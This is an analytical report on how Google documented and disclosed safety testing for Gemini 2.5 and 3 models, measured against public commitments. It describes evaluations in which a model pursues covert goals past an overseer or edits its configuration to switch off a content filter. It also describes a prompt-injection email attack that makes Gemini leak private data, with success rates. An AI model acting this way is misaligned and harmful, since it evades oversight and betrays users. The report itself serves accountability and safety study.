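The tests for deceptive alignment measure whether a model could undermine human control if it tried. In the stealth challenges, Google gives the model a devious goal to pursue without raising suspicion. In one, the model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more by breaking the company's rules, if an overseer doesn't catch it. The situational-awareness challenges require the model to understand its own setup and change it, for example by editing a configuration file to switch off a swear-word filter so it can write an angry email.

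The 03-25 version solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges. Google called its performance moderate on stealth and poor on situational awareness, and concluded that the model had reached neither CCL because it was not competent enough at both. The model made 50 attempts at each situational-awareness challenge and failed every attempt on eight of them. It succeeded at least once on the other three, but Google counts only two as solved and doesn't give its threshold in the card.

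### Could results for Gemini 2.0 vouch for Gemini 2.5?

Google opened its results by saying that, after testing Gemini 2.0, it was confident that the model's successor would probably stay below every CCL. The claim depends on the gap between each alert threshold and its CCL, which Google calls a safety buffer. If a model scores below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. This assumption holds only if abilities grow by less than the buffer from one round to the next.

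Google refers readers to its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) for the assumption behind this, which the paper calls "approximate continuity". This is the assumption that general AI abilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. The evidence for it is respectable. Large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Researchers can predict scores on broad benchmarks to within about 20 percentage points when they extrapolate to ten times as much computing power. Individual skills are less predictable, but a model almost never goes from guessing to near-mastery in a single step.

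The paper also describes limits to this assumption. A new way of using a model can raise its abilities with few added resources, and if someone outside the company discovers one, users may suddenly gain abilities that never went through safety testing. The assumption also doesn't cover growth over calendar time. If AI speeds up research by doing more of it, abilities may leap from one month to the next while still growing smoothly relative to research effort. Google tests at regular intervals of time, but it also tests when a model shows an exceptional jump in ability.

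Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have met that extra trigger. In the technical report, Google says it ran its full set of tests because the model showed "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. That weakens the opening claim, because the more Gemini 2.5 improved on Gemini 2.0, the less the older model's results could guarantee about it. For deceptive alignment, nobody can check the extrapolation from Gemini 2.0 at all, because Google had improved the tests so much since then that it called the results incomparable.

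One can read the cyber alert in Google's favour. Google had predicted that Gemini 2.5 would not reach a CCL, and by its own assessment it was right. The warning also came before the model reached the CCL, as Google had intended. But Google published neither the alert threshold nor the CCL as a score, so outsiders can't tell how close the model was to the CCL. From that point, Google could no longer use the same argument for Cyber Uplift Level 1.

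Google accepted this and said it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards, but it didn't describe the safeguards. Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also allows it to move the alert threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer is "no longer adequate". Google did not mention doing so. It repeated some of the cyber tests when the 05-06 version came out. The new version solved 5 of 8 easy, 13 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges, for a total of 22, compared with 21 for the March version. Google again concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. In the other three domains, it reported no tests of the new version and relied on the March model's results.

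The card does not date Google's tests of the 03-25 version, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether they came before or after launch. If Google had the results by 25 March, it launched the model knowing about the cyber alert and did not disclose it for almost five weeks. If it ran the tests in April, it launched the model relying on Gemini 2.0's results and learned of the alert after opening the model to everyone with the Gemini app. The claim about Gemini 2.0 fits April testing better, because a company that already had results for the new model would have little need to cite the old one. But in the first card, Google listed the FSF tests among those it conducted before release.

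### What changed between the versions

The frontier safety section was the main addition, but Google also rewrote parts of the original card. It had recomputed the everyday safety scores with revised tests, so comparing the May figures with the April ones would have misrepresented the May update. On the revised tests, the 05-06 version improved on Gemini 1.5 Pro by 10.9 points in following instructions safely, a much larger gain than the March version's 4.3 points. Next to the 12.6 points in the April card, the update would have looked like a step backwards. On text, the new version's violations fell by 8.6 points, only 1.6 points better than the March version's result on the same tests. Next to the 3.6 points in the April card, that improvement would have looked much larger.

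In April, Google promised in the card's introduction to publish further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By 9 May it had replaced that sentence with a statement that it may update model cards "from time-to-time", for example to include new evaluations of a revised model.

The frontier safety section was probably the report that was "coming soon", but Google dropped its promise of regular reports without explanation. Putting the results in the card is arguably more convenient for readers, who have only one document to read. But a card appears when Google releases or updates a model, while a regular series would have obliged Google to publish on a schedule and could have covered models it had not yet released, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project had hoped in April. In the May card, Google still committed to running frontier safety tests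 regularly, but no longer to publishing the results regularly.

### What Google still left out

Despite its gaps, the expanded card was among the more detailed documents of its kind. Partly for that reason, Reed and colleagues compared its June edition with OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. They checked each biology and chemistry test in the three reports against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to judge such results. Google's best-documented test fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 items that applied to it, while OpenAI's best met 11 of 20 and Anthropic's 11 of 23. Google did better on one point, as the only one of the three companies to give confidence intervals for its virology results.

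Stein-Perlman took a harsher view of all three companies. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that they usually don't explain why results that often look strong should count as evidence of safety. That describes the cyber and biology parts of Google's card fairly well. They give the number of challenges the model solved but not the number that would have led Google to call it dangerous.

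The largest omission was outside testing. In the card, Google says that third parties also test its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it reports "solely on internal evaluations". It doesn't name the testers or describe what they found. Google later summarised outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the technical report, again without naming the testers. Those tests were of version 05-06, which Google released eight days after the expanded card.

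## Did the delay break Google's commitments?

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians publicly accused Google of breaking its AI safety commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments are worded loosely enough for both sides to argue their case. Most of the criticism was about the late model card, but none of the companies had promised to publish by a particular date. The case against Google is stronger on disclosing government testing, because for almost five months after reporters first asked, it did not say whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

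Nobody seriously disputes that the promises covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn judged it "almost certainly" in scope of the White House commitments, which apply to models more powerful than the industry's frontier. Rivals beat it on some benchmarks in Google's own card, but the test is whether a model is more powerful "overall", and Google had launched it as the leader. The White House changed the definition when more companies signed in September 2023. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the later wording covers any model more powerful than its developer's previous best, which is an easier test to meet. Under the Seoul commitments, a model need only match the best. OpenAI defended itself on scope in April 2025, when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model", but Google could hardly have done the same for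 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The open letter of August 2025

PauseAI was already making its case before a protest it called for 30 June 2025. On 29 August its British branch, PauseAI UK, published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. TIME, which saw the letter before publication, counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the list on the campaign's page later reached 63.

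Only 14 of the 63 are members of the House of Commons. Another 20 are peers, two are bishops, and 27 sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They come from more than ten parties. The best known include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

The signatories accuse Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, and above all paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. They also cite the promises to assess models before deploying them and to be publicly transparent about it. They reject the "experimental" label as an excuse, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use is "deployed in every meaningful sense". They make three demands:

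- Google should define "deployment" as the point at which the public can use a model.
- It should publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested the model, and give the exact timing of their tests.

Each demand goes further than the Seoul text, which does not define "deployment", set a date for safety reports or commit the companies to naming anyone. The demands are sensible, but they are closer to amendments than to a request that Google do what it had already agreed to.

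In its letter, PauseAI UK also wrote that the first card came "a month later", but it came 22 days after the launch. The letter left out the frontier safety results that Google added on 28 April, and the outside tests that Google summarised, without naming the testers, in its mid-2025 technical report. By August, the complaint about missing results was therefore largely out of date for this model, but the complaint about who had tested it, and when, still applied.

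Other companies had done as badly or worse. TIME noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told the magazine that his group was also worried about other apparent violations but had picked Google because Google DeepMind's headquarters were nearby in London.

### What Google replied

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments," and named the Seoul commitments among them. The spokesperson added that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had too. *Fortune* received the same sentence (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

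TIME also obtained details missing from the *Fortune* article. Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and with a "diverse group of external experts", including three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March. Someone reading only the spokesperson's sentence would probably have assumed that the government's checks came before the release.

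TIME gives no date for the other testers. If Google did not give the British government early access, it may well have given it to no one else, but that is a guess. The outside tests in the technical report used the 05-06 version, so at least some of this testing probably took place weeks after the launch.

Both articles place the Seoul summit in February 2024. The UK government announced the commitments on the summit's opening day, 21 May 2024.

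### Is an experimental model "deployed"?

Paragraph I of the Seoul text commits companies to assessing the risks of a model "before deploying" it. The text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment. Google could therefore argue that an experimental release is a trial that comes before deployment. It has not quite made that argument, because Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, used the "experimental" label only to explain the missing model card.

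The argument has some merit. A developer that gives a few thousand people access to a model, watches what happens and then expands access will find problems it would miss in the laboratory. If every such step counted as deployment, the developer would have to finish its whole assessment before any outsider used the model, and gradual release would lose much of its purpose.

The launch wasn't a trial in any ordinary sense, because within ten days Google had opened the model to everyone with the Gemini app and begun selling it to developers as a preview. The letter's signatories are right on this point.

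The label matters even less under the other two texts. The White House commitments concern "public releases", and Google's own release notes called this version "a public experimental Gemini model". The G7 code calls for testing before "placement on the market", and a model with a price list is on the market. Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) ties its strictest internal review to general availability, which came in June, but Google's own framework can't determine what a word means in a promise the company made jointly with 15 others.

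### Did Google promise to publish by a certain date?

Google's best defence is that none of the three texts sets a deadline for publishing safety results. The Seoul signatories could have set one, since they gave themselves until the next summit to publish their safety frameworks. On a literal reading, a model card that appears after 22 days still counts as published.

The case against Google rests on the purpose of the reports. In the sixth White House commitment, the companies acknowledge that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". People used Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without that information. The preamble supports the case more strongly. It describes a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes testing them, submitting them to external testing, assessing their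 risks and "making the results of those assessments public". Read literally, this requires publication before launch. But the preamble is a statement of principle, and in the numbered commitment the companies promise only to publish reports "for" their significant releases, without saying when.

The literal reading also has the absurd consequence that a company could publish its report on any date, even after withdrawing the model, and still claim to have kept its word. The promise has to include a reasonable time limit, and what is reasonable depends on when Google finished its tests. If it had the results on 25 March, as Doshi's account implies, it is hard to see why a card this short took 22 days and the frontier safety results 34. If it didn't have them, it released the model without them, which is a more serious problem than publishing them late.

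A strict rule requiring model cards on launch day would also have drawbacks. Staff might rush the tests to meet a marketing date, or put off more useful safety work to write up results. A fixed deadline of, say, a month after launch would avoid most of these problems. Google was free to announce one, but it told the OECD only that it would publish "regularly".

Critics have paid little attention to another sentence in the Seoul text. The companies accepted that their approaches to meeting the commitments might evolve, and promised that if so they would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Between the first card and the 9 May edition, Google deleted its promise to report on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences" and gave no reason. It is debatable whether a publishing schedule is part of a company's "approach". If it is, Google broke its Seoul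 promise to explain such changes, whether or not it missed a deadline.

### Do the exceptions excuse the delay?

The White House text exempts dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish, and paragraph VII of the Seoul text exempts risky or commercially sensitive information. These exceptions allow a company to leave that material out, but they don't give it extra time to publish the rest.

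An exception could justify a delay if, for instance, a company found a dangerous weakness and needed a few weeks to fix it. The cyberattack alert does not seem to be such a case, because Google published it on 28 April without describing any new safeguard and judged that the model had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). Google also did not rely on the exceptions in the replies that *Fortune* and TIME reported.

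They cover some of what Google never published, such as the exact questions it asked about biological weapons and the bottlenecks its experts had in mind. They less clearly cover the score that triggers a cyber alert, since knowing it would help an attacker very little. The Seoul text ends with the statement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", without specifying who should be able to do so. Google complied if its own staff are enough, but not if outsiders should be able to check, because it published neither the alert threshold nor the CCL as a score.

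Companies should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors such as their home government, which for Google is the US government. In April, Nolan and Kahn had asked about both the American and British AI Safety Institutes, but Google's August statements, as published, mention only the British one. It is unknown whether the US government received anything that the public did not.

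### Can testing after release count?

Google has not said when it ran the FSF evaluations, and this is the main doubt about its own testing. If it ran them before 25 March, it kept the core promise of paragraph I. If it ran them in April, it relied on Gemini 2.0's results when it launched the model. Under paragraph I, an assessment should consider "model capabilities", and those of an older, weaker model are a poor substitute. Relying on them would be the most serious breach in this episode. Google could settle the question by publishing the date of the evaluations.

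The Seoul wording on outside testing is weaker than the critics suggest. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document to the letter, quotes paragraph I as saying that companies "should also consider results from […] external evaluations as appropriate". The quotation omits the words "internal and". Under the full wording, a company can argue that it considered internal results and did not find external ones appropriate. The paragraph also gives UK AISI no special role, because it is not part of Google's home government. PauseAI seems to have recognized this weakness, since it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the paragraph.

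The spirit of the commitments still matters. Tests after a launch can't influence the decision to launch, but they are still useful because Google runs Gemini on its own computers and can change or withdraw it, unlike a developer that has released its model's weights. To justify launching before it had outside results, Google would have to say that it thought them unnecessary for the strongest model it had released, even though it had cited its use of outside testers on Gemini 1.5 as an example of good practice. It has not given that explanation.

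British officials had wanted early access for some time. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their systems to testing before deployment. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so. Late access was therefore a familiar complaint when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, though the earlier complaint concerned a different agreement.

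The White House text is firmer on outside testing, and PauseAI UK didn't use it. In the first commitment, companies promise red-teaming that draws on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with particular attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. Under the preamble, external testing comes before a product reaches the public. If no outsider tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, Google fell short of the preamble. Whether it also broke the first commitment depends, again, on whether tests "for" a release can take place after it.

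### Who tested the model?

The charge is strongest on Paragraph VIII, in which Google promised to explain how outsiders "such as governments" take part, "if at all". Google could have kept that promise by saying that no government had tested the model, but not by leaving the question unanswered. Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that Google had left it unanswered, and called this a potential violation. PauseAI later called it an explicit violation.

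Google has some defences. The paragraph has no deadline and doesn't require a company to name its testers. One could also read it as covering a company's general process, which Google had described to the OECD on 22 April, using Gemini 1.5 as the example. Google mentioned third-party testers in the expanded card and summarised their findings in the technical report.

Those defences justify withholding names, but they don't justify Google's silence on whether governments were involved. Governments were the signatories' first example of an outside party. Google left the question open from early April until 29 August, when it answered in an email to TIME. It gave no reason for the delay, and since it did eventually answer, it can hardly have thought the information dangerous or commercially sensitive. For those months, PauseAI's charge of an explicit violation is fair.

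The letter does not address the second half of Paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain how outsiders judge whether a safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Google had said little about this beyond stating in its framework that it "may" use external evaluators.

### How Google scored before the launch

Wang and colleagues have made the most systematic check of companies against the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text, and scored 16 companies on what each had made public. Google met 23 indicators, or 76.7%, behind OpenAI at 83.3% and Anthropic at 80%. The average across the companies was a little over half.

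The result doesn't show that Google met its commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, almost three months before the launch. They scored whether a company had published something, not how promptly, so a report published three weeks late could earn the same score as one published on launch day. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had done other things that counted against it.

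Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were ambiguous. The White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of completion, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. They also note that the commitments outlived the Biden administration. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' promises, so Google could not have argued that they had lapsed by March 2025.

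Google lost one mark for not reporting the results of adversarial testing, which the companies had promised to include in their reports. It lost another because its red-teaming did not visibly cover every risk on the White House list. In the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google again listed human red-teaming among its methods without giving any results from it. That would have fallen short of the commitment even if the card had come out on 25 March.

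## Did the rest of the Gemini 2.5 series get its documents on time?

After the 22-day wait for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google published or updated cards for most later 2.5 releases within days, and for the last two, Deep Think and Computer Use, on the day of release. But of these later releases, Deep Think is the only one for which Google has published results from all four domains of its frontier safety tests.

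### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a smaller, cheaper model than 2.5 Pro. Google launched it in preview on 17 April 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2025), a security review by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. Flash had no model card when Gülen wrote on 18 April. Google had probably published one by the end of the month, because the OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), a 29 April entry in a database of AI incidents, gives results from Google's tests. If that date is right, Flash users waited at most 12 days for the card.

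On Google's automated tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1 percentage points on text prompts and 9.6 on prompts with images. The OECD entry describes the first figure as "4.1% more unsafe text", which understates the increase because it treats percentage points as a percentage. If the old model had broken the rules on 10% of prompts, the new one would have broken them on 14.1%, or 41% more often. Google confirmed the worse results to reporters in early May, when it was planning to open Gemini to children under 13 with parental controls.

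Google defends the results in the 26 June edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025). It had trained the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the score for following instructions safely rose by 30.1 points. Staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that nearly all were false alarms or "not egregious", mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had requested for creative work such as historical fiction.

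This is plausible, since a model that refuses less will also let more through, and a different test supports it. In its June technical report, Google published how often automated attackers got each model to break its rule on dangerous content, such as instructions for causing real-world harm. The rates on this more serious material were close, at 26.9% for 2.5 Flash and 25.2% for 2.0 Flash.

By 26 June, however, the decline on the original tests had grown. The generally available version of Flash was 8.7 points worse than 2.0 Flash on text and 12.9 points worse on images. The preview had been slightly better than 2.0 Flash across several languages, but the finished version was slightly worse. Google measured the finished version's benchmark scores on a preview dated 20 May, which suggests the two were the same model. If so, everyone using Flash in the Gemini app had the less strict version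 for about a month before its general release.

Google ran no frontier safety tests on Flash. It reasoned that Flash was less capable than 2.5 Pro, which had not reached any critical capability level (CCL), so Flash was unlikely to reach one either. That argument is sound if Flash is weaker, and on most benchmarks it was. For example, Flash scored 11.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 17.8% for the May version of Pro. But Google did not mention in the Flash card that Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

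### The May and June versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro

For the 05-06 version of 2.5 Pro, Google repeated only some of the cyber tests and otherwise relied on the March results. The benchmarks in Google's updated card partly support that decision. The new version was better at writing code, scoring 75.6% on one benchmark against 70.4% for the March version, but slightly worse at nearly everything else, including mathematics, science questions and factual accuracy. If the model had not become stronger overall, the March results on biology and deception probably still held. The March result on machine-learning research is a weaker guide to the new version because that work also depends on coding, and Google did not repeat the test.

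The next preview came out on 5 June, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It is unclear when this version got its card. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the latest 2.5 Pro card to 27 June, but an earlier June edition may have covered the preview. Google ran cyber tests on the preview, and a chart it later published with Deep Think gives results for the 05-06 and June versions together, with 50 attempts at each challenge.

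Google had therefore kept part of the promise it made after the cyber alert, to test more often. It also seems to have made the June preview the finished product, since it later referred to a single "Gemini 2.5 Pro (06-2025)". Both Pro and Flash were generally available by about 17 June, when Google listed them in its technical report without "preview" in their names.

### Did the technical report keep Google's April promise?

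Google promised in April to publish one technical report per model family, with the next to come after general availability. The report is dated 17 June, so Google met that schedule, but people had already been using 2.5 Pro for 84 days.

The report groups Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite with the 2.5 models as one family, "Gemini 2.X". Google never published a separate report for the 2.0 generation. In December 2024, about six months before this report, it had launched an experimental 2.0 model that reasons before answering.

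The safety section is much fuller than the card's. Google describes how it filtered training data, wrote examples of safe behaviour and rewarded the model for good answers. Google also measured how often the model repeats its training data word for word, using a sample of more than 700,000 documents. The most useful additions are actual failure rates, which the cards had not given.

Some of these come from automated red-teaming, in which Google used other Gemini models to try to trick the model under test into breaking a rule. Another Gemini model scored each attempt, and the attacking models used the scores to improve. They got 2.5 Pro to break the dangerous-content rule in 24.3% of cases, compared with 43.5% for 1.5 Pro. Ordinary users would see far fewer violations, since these rates come from deliberate attacks. The method may also miss weaknesses that the attacking and judging models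 share with the model they are testing.

Google also tested whether an attacker could make Gemini leak a user's private information, such as a passport number. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, and the user asks Gemini to summarise it. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the information to the attacker. Google wrote the malicious emails with three automated methods and tried the best ones on 500 new scenarios.

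| Method of writing the malicious email | 2.5 Flash: attacks that succeeded | 2.5 Pro: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Another model refines the wording, using the estimated chance of success | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Random fragments added to a plain request | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Search for persuasive wording, using only Gemini's replies | 53.6% | 30.8% |

Google calls 2.5 Pro less resistant than Flash, which is true for the first two attack methods but not the third. Both models did better than the 1.5 models, but 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest finished model, still failed more than half the time against two of the attacks. Google deserves credit for publishing that result.

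The everyday safety scores changed again. The 05-06 version had 8.6 points fewer text violations than Gemini 1.5 Pro in the May card, but 2.5 Pro had 0.9 points fewer in the technical report. Google warned that it had revised the text tests, so the two figures aren't comparable. It gave no such warning for images, where the result went from a 2.8-point improvement in May to a 1.8-point decline in the report. That change may reflect the model itself, though Google reported no egregious cases.

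Google writes that it brings in independent groups, "including domain experts and a government body", when a model has new capabilities or is much better than earlier ones. This bears on the dispute about government testing. Google had described 2.5 Pro as a marked improvement, so a careful reader could have guessed in June that a government had tested it. But Google did not name the body or say whether it had tested 2.5 Pro, and critics did not get a plain answer until August.

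Google did not mention the frontier safety results in the introduction to the June edition. In a later edition, it added a sentence there saying that 2.5 Pro had improved significantly in some dangerous capabilities but had not reached any CCL.

### Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that considers several possible answers in parallel before replying. Google previewed it at its developer conference on 20 May 2025, according to TechTarget's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think explained*. In a post for the conference, Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" because Deep Think was "defining the frontier", and that it would give the model to trusted testers first. In March, Google had released 2.5 Pro to all users of its app four days after announcing it.

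Google released Deep Think to its Ultra subscribers on 1 August, 73 days after the preview, as TradeTheNews' *Launches Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Ultra subscribers* (2025) reported that day. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the same date, and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, linked to it that day. Google had called Deep Think "an experimental, enhanced reasoning mode" in May, but this time it didn't use the word "experimental" as a reason to hold back the card.

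Google ran the full set of frontier tests because it found "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and earlier 2.5 Pro models. The model had reached two alert thresholds:

- **Cyber Uplift Level 1**, which 2.5 Pro had already crossed. Deep Think solved 27 of 48 challenges on the newer cyber benchmark, including 4 of the 12 hard ones. In the technical report, Google had credited 2.5 Pro with 6 hard challenges, but it had since made some of the challenges more difficult, so this was not a step backwards. Google judged that the model had not reached the CCL.
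- **CBRN Uplift Level 1**, the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This alert was new. Google could not decide whether Deep Think had also reached the CCL itself, and wrote that it needed "more evaluation" to find out.

Google was sure that the model had reached the early warning level but unsure whether it had reached the critical level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* confused the two, reporting that the model had crossed "a critical threshold" and "may have" reached the early warning.

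The weapons finding depended mainly on a new exercise. Eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through specific attack scenarios, then estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model's help and how much time it would save. They judged that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift" in some parts of an attack compared with searching the web. Google did not publish the estimates. Its regular tests still included no open-ended questions about chemical weapons, although the exercise may have covered some.

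Google launched the model without a final answer on whether it had reached the CCL. It treated the model as if it might have, and applied safeguards. These included blocking dangerous answers, having software and then people review usage for signs of misuse, and disabling abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed a safety case for these measures before launch. Google reasoned that building a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so an attacker would have to ask many questions and would probably be caught.

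The framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL, so preparing one early was cautious. But Google published neither the safety case nor any figures on how often people got past the safeguards, so outsiders can't check whether it was right to launch. Google also had only interim results from outside testers on weapons and cyberattacks, and their work on deceptive alignment was still under way. If the purpose of the extra time was to get outside opinions before release, 73 days was not enough.

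There is at least good evidence that Google ran its own tests before the launch. It tested a preliminary build with a slightly different prompt from the one users got, and said it did not think the difference mattered. The difference slightly weakens the evidence, but the evidence still settles whether Google tested before launch, which remains an open question for the March version of 2.5 Pro.

The other two domains produced no alerts. Deep Think scored 0.96 on the machine-learning research benchmark, up from 0.73 for the March model, but Google judged its overall performance similar to 2.5 Pro's and below the threshold. It solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google left out a fifth stealth challenge, assuming Deep Think would solve it because earlier models had.

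### Computer Use

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a web browser by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type, got its model card on time. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) is dated 7 October 2025, and Google points readers to it in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*. However, Google had not run any frontier tests on the model. It declared the model "not in scope" for its Frontier Safety Framework because people could use it only through a tool limited to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces.

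That argument is strong for biology, because the model outputs the next action on a screen and would be an awkward source of laboratory advice. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because Google's benchmark includes finding information about a target and using common tools, and a model that operates a browser can do some of both. Google had also built Computer Use from the June version of 2.5 Pro, a model family that had already crossed the cyber alert threshold. The added risk was probably small, since an attacker could already use 2.5 Pro itself, but Google did not make that argument.

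Computer Use was the kind of further-trained model that Kevin Bankston had worried about in April. For everyday safety, Google relied mainly on its results for 2.5 Pro. It promised in the card to list results from its development tests, but it described only risks and safeguards and gave no scores. One of the risks is hidden instructions on web pages, which are similar to the email attack that had succeeded against 2.5 Pro in up to 63.8% of scenarios. Google had trained the new model to ask for confirmation before risky actions if the developer instructs it to, and had added a monitor to block forbidden actions, but it did not report how often such attacks still worked.

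### The dates side by side

| Release | Released (2025) | Card | Frontier tests on that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, 03-25 | 25 March | 16 April; frontier results 28 April | All four domains |
| 2.5 Flash preview | 17 April | By about 29 April | None |
| 2.5 Pro, 05-06 | 6 May | 9 May | Some cyber tests |
| 2.5 Flash, updated preview | 20 May | 20 May | None |
| 2.5 Pro, June preview | 5 June | Unclear; 27 June at the latest | Cyber tests at least |
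| 2.5 Flash and Pro, finished versions | About 17 June | Updated 26 and 27 June; technical report 17 June | None for Flash; the finished Pro was probably the June preview |
| Deep Think | 1 August | 1 August | All four domains |
| Computer Use | 7 October | 7 October | None |

The delays got shorter after April. Deep Think is the only clear comparison with the March launch, because it was the only later release in the series that Google considered a large enough advance to need full tests. Google published Deep Think's frontier results on the first day, compared with the 35th for the March model. But waiting was easier with Deep Think than it would have been with a model meant for everyone, because Google had announced it ten weeks in advance and sold it only to subscribers to its most expensive plan.

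Google's index doesn't show the improvement because it gives only the date of each card's latest version. It lists the 2.5 Pro card as updated on 27 June 2025 and omits the earlier dates of 16 and 28 April. It lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, the strongest model of the previous generation, with a note that Google released it "as an experimental model only". The exemption that Tulsee Doshi claimed for 2.5 Pro in April was therefore not created for that launch.

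## What did Google publish with Gemini 3 Pro?

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 18 November 2025. On the same day it published a model card and a separate 25-page report on its frontier safety tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model card had come 22 days after release and the frontier safety results after 34. This time, critics complained that Google gave its conclusions without the numbers needed to check them.

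### The documents came out with the model

The card appeared a few hours before the launch, apparently by accident. Google put it on its public file server that morning and then removed it, but readers had already saved copies. One mirrored copy of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a timestamp of 13:16 Central European Time, or 7:16 in New York. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, copied the benchmark scores and noted that the link no longer worked. In the Hacker News thread *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a commenter took the date in the file's title, 18 November, as proof that the launch was coming that day. Goldman (2025) reported the launch in *Fortune* at 11:00 New York time, in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*.

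Google dated both the model card and the report on its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) only "November 2025". But the FSF report was public on launch day, when The Stack, a technology news site, linked to it and quoted it in an article on the release.

Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users and that everyone in the app could use the new model from that day. Google called the release a "preview" but published a model card with it. In April, Tulsee Doshi had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro's card would follow once that model reached general availability, so by November Google no longer treated a model's unfinished status as a reason to delay its card. Google held back Deep Think, the mode that spends longer on hard problems, and said it needed extra weeks for safety testing.

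The card that Google now hosts has two sentences, missing from the mirrored copy, saying that safety tests of Deep Think mode gave results consistent with those of the ordinary model. Google was still testing Deep Think on launch day, so it probably added the sentences later, but it left the date as "November 2025" and gave no revision note. When it changed the 2.5 Pro card in May, it had marked the changes under headings labeled "Update".

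### A fuller card with the same kind of safety scores

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it gives "more essential information" than earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended use. The April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro described the training data in two short paragraphs. The new card lists its sources: public datasets, web crawlers, commercial licences, users of Google's products, material that Google bought or produced itself, and AI-generated text. It also says that Google honours robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers what to leave alone. The card still names no datasets and gives no quantities, so readers can't tell how much user data went into the model.

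The list partly addresses an outside criticism. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gave Google zero for explaining how it acquires data. The description it scored was similar to the general paragraph in this card but had no list of sources.

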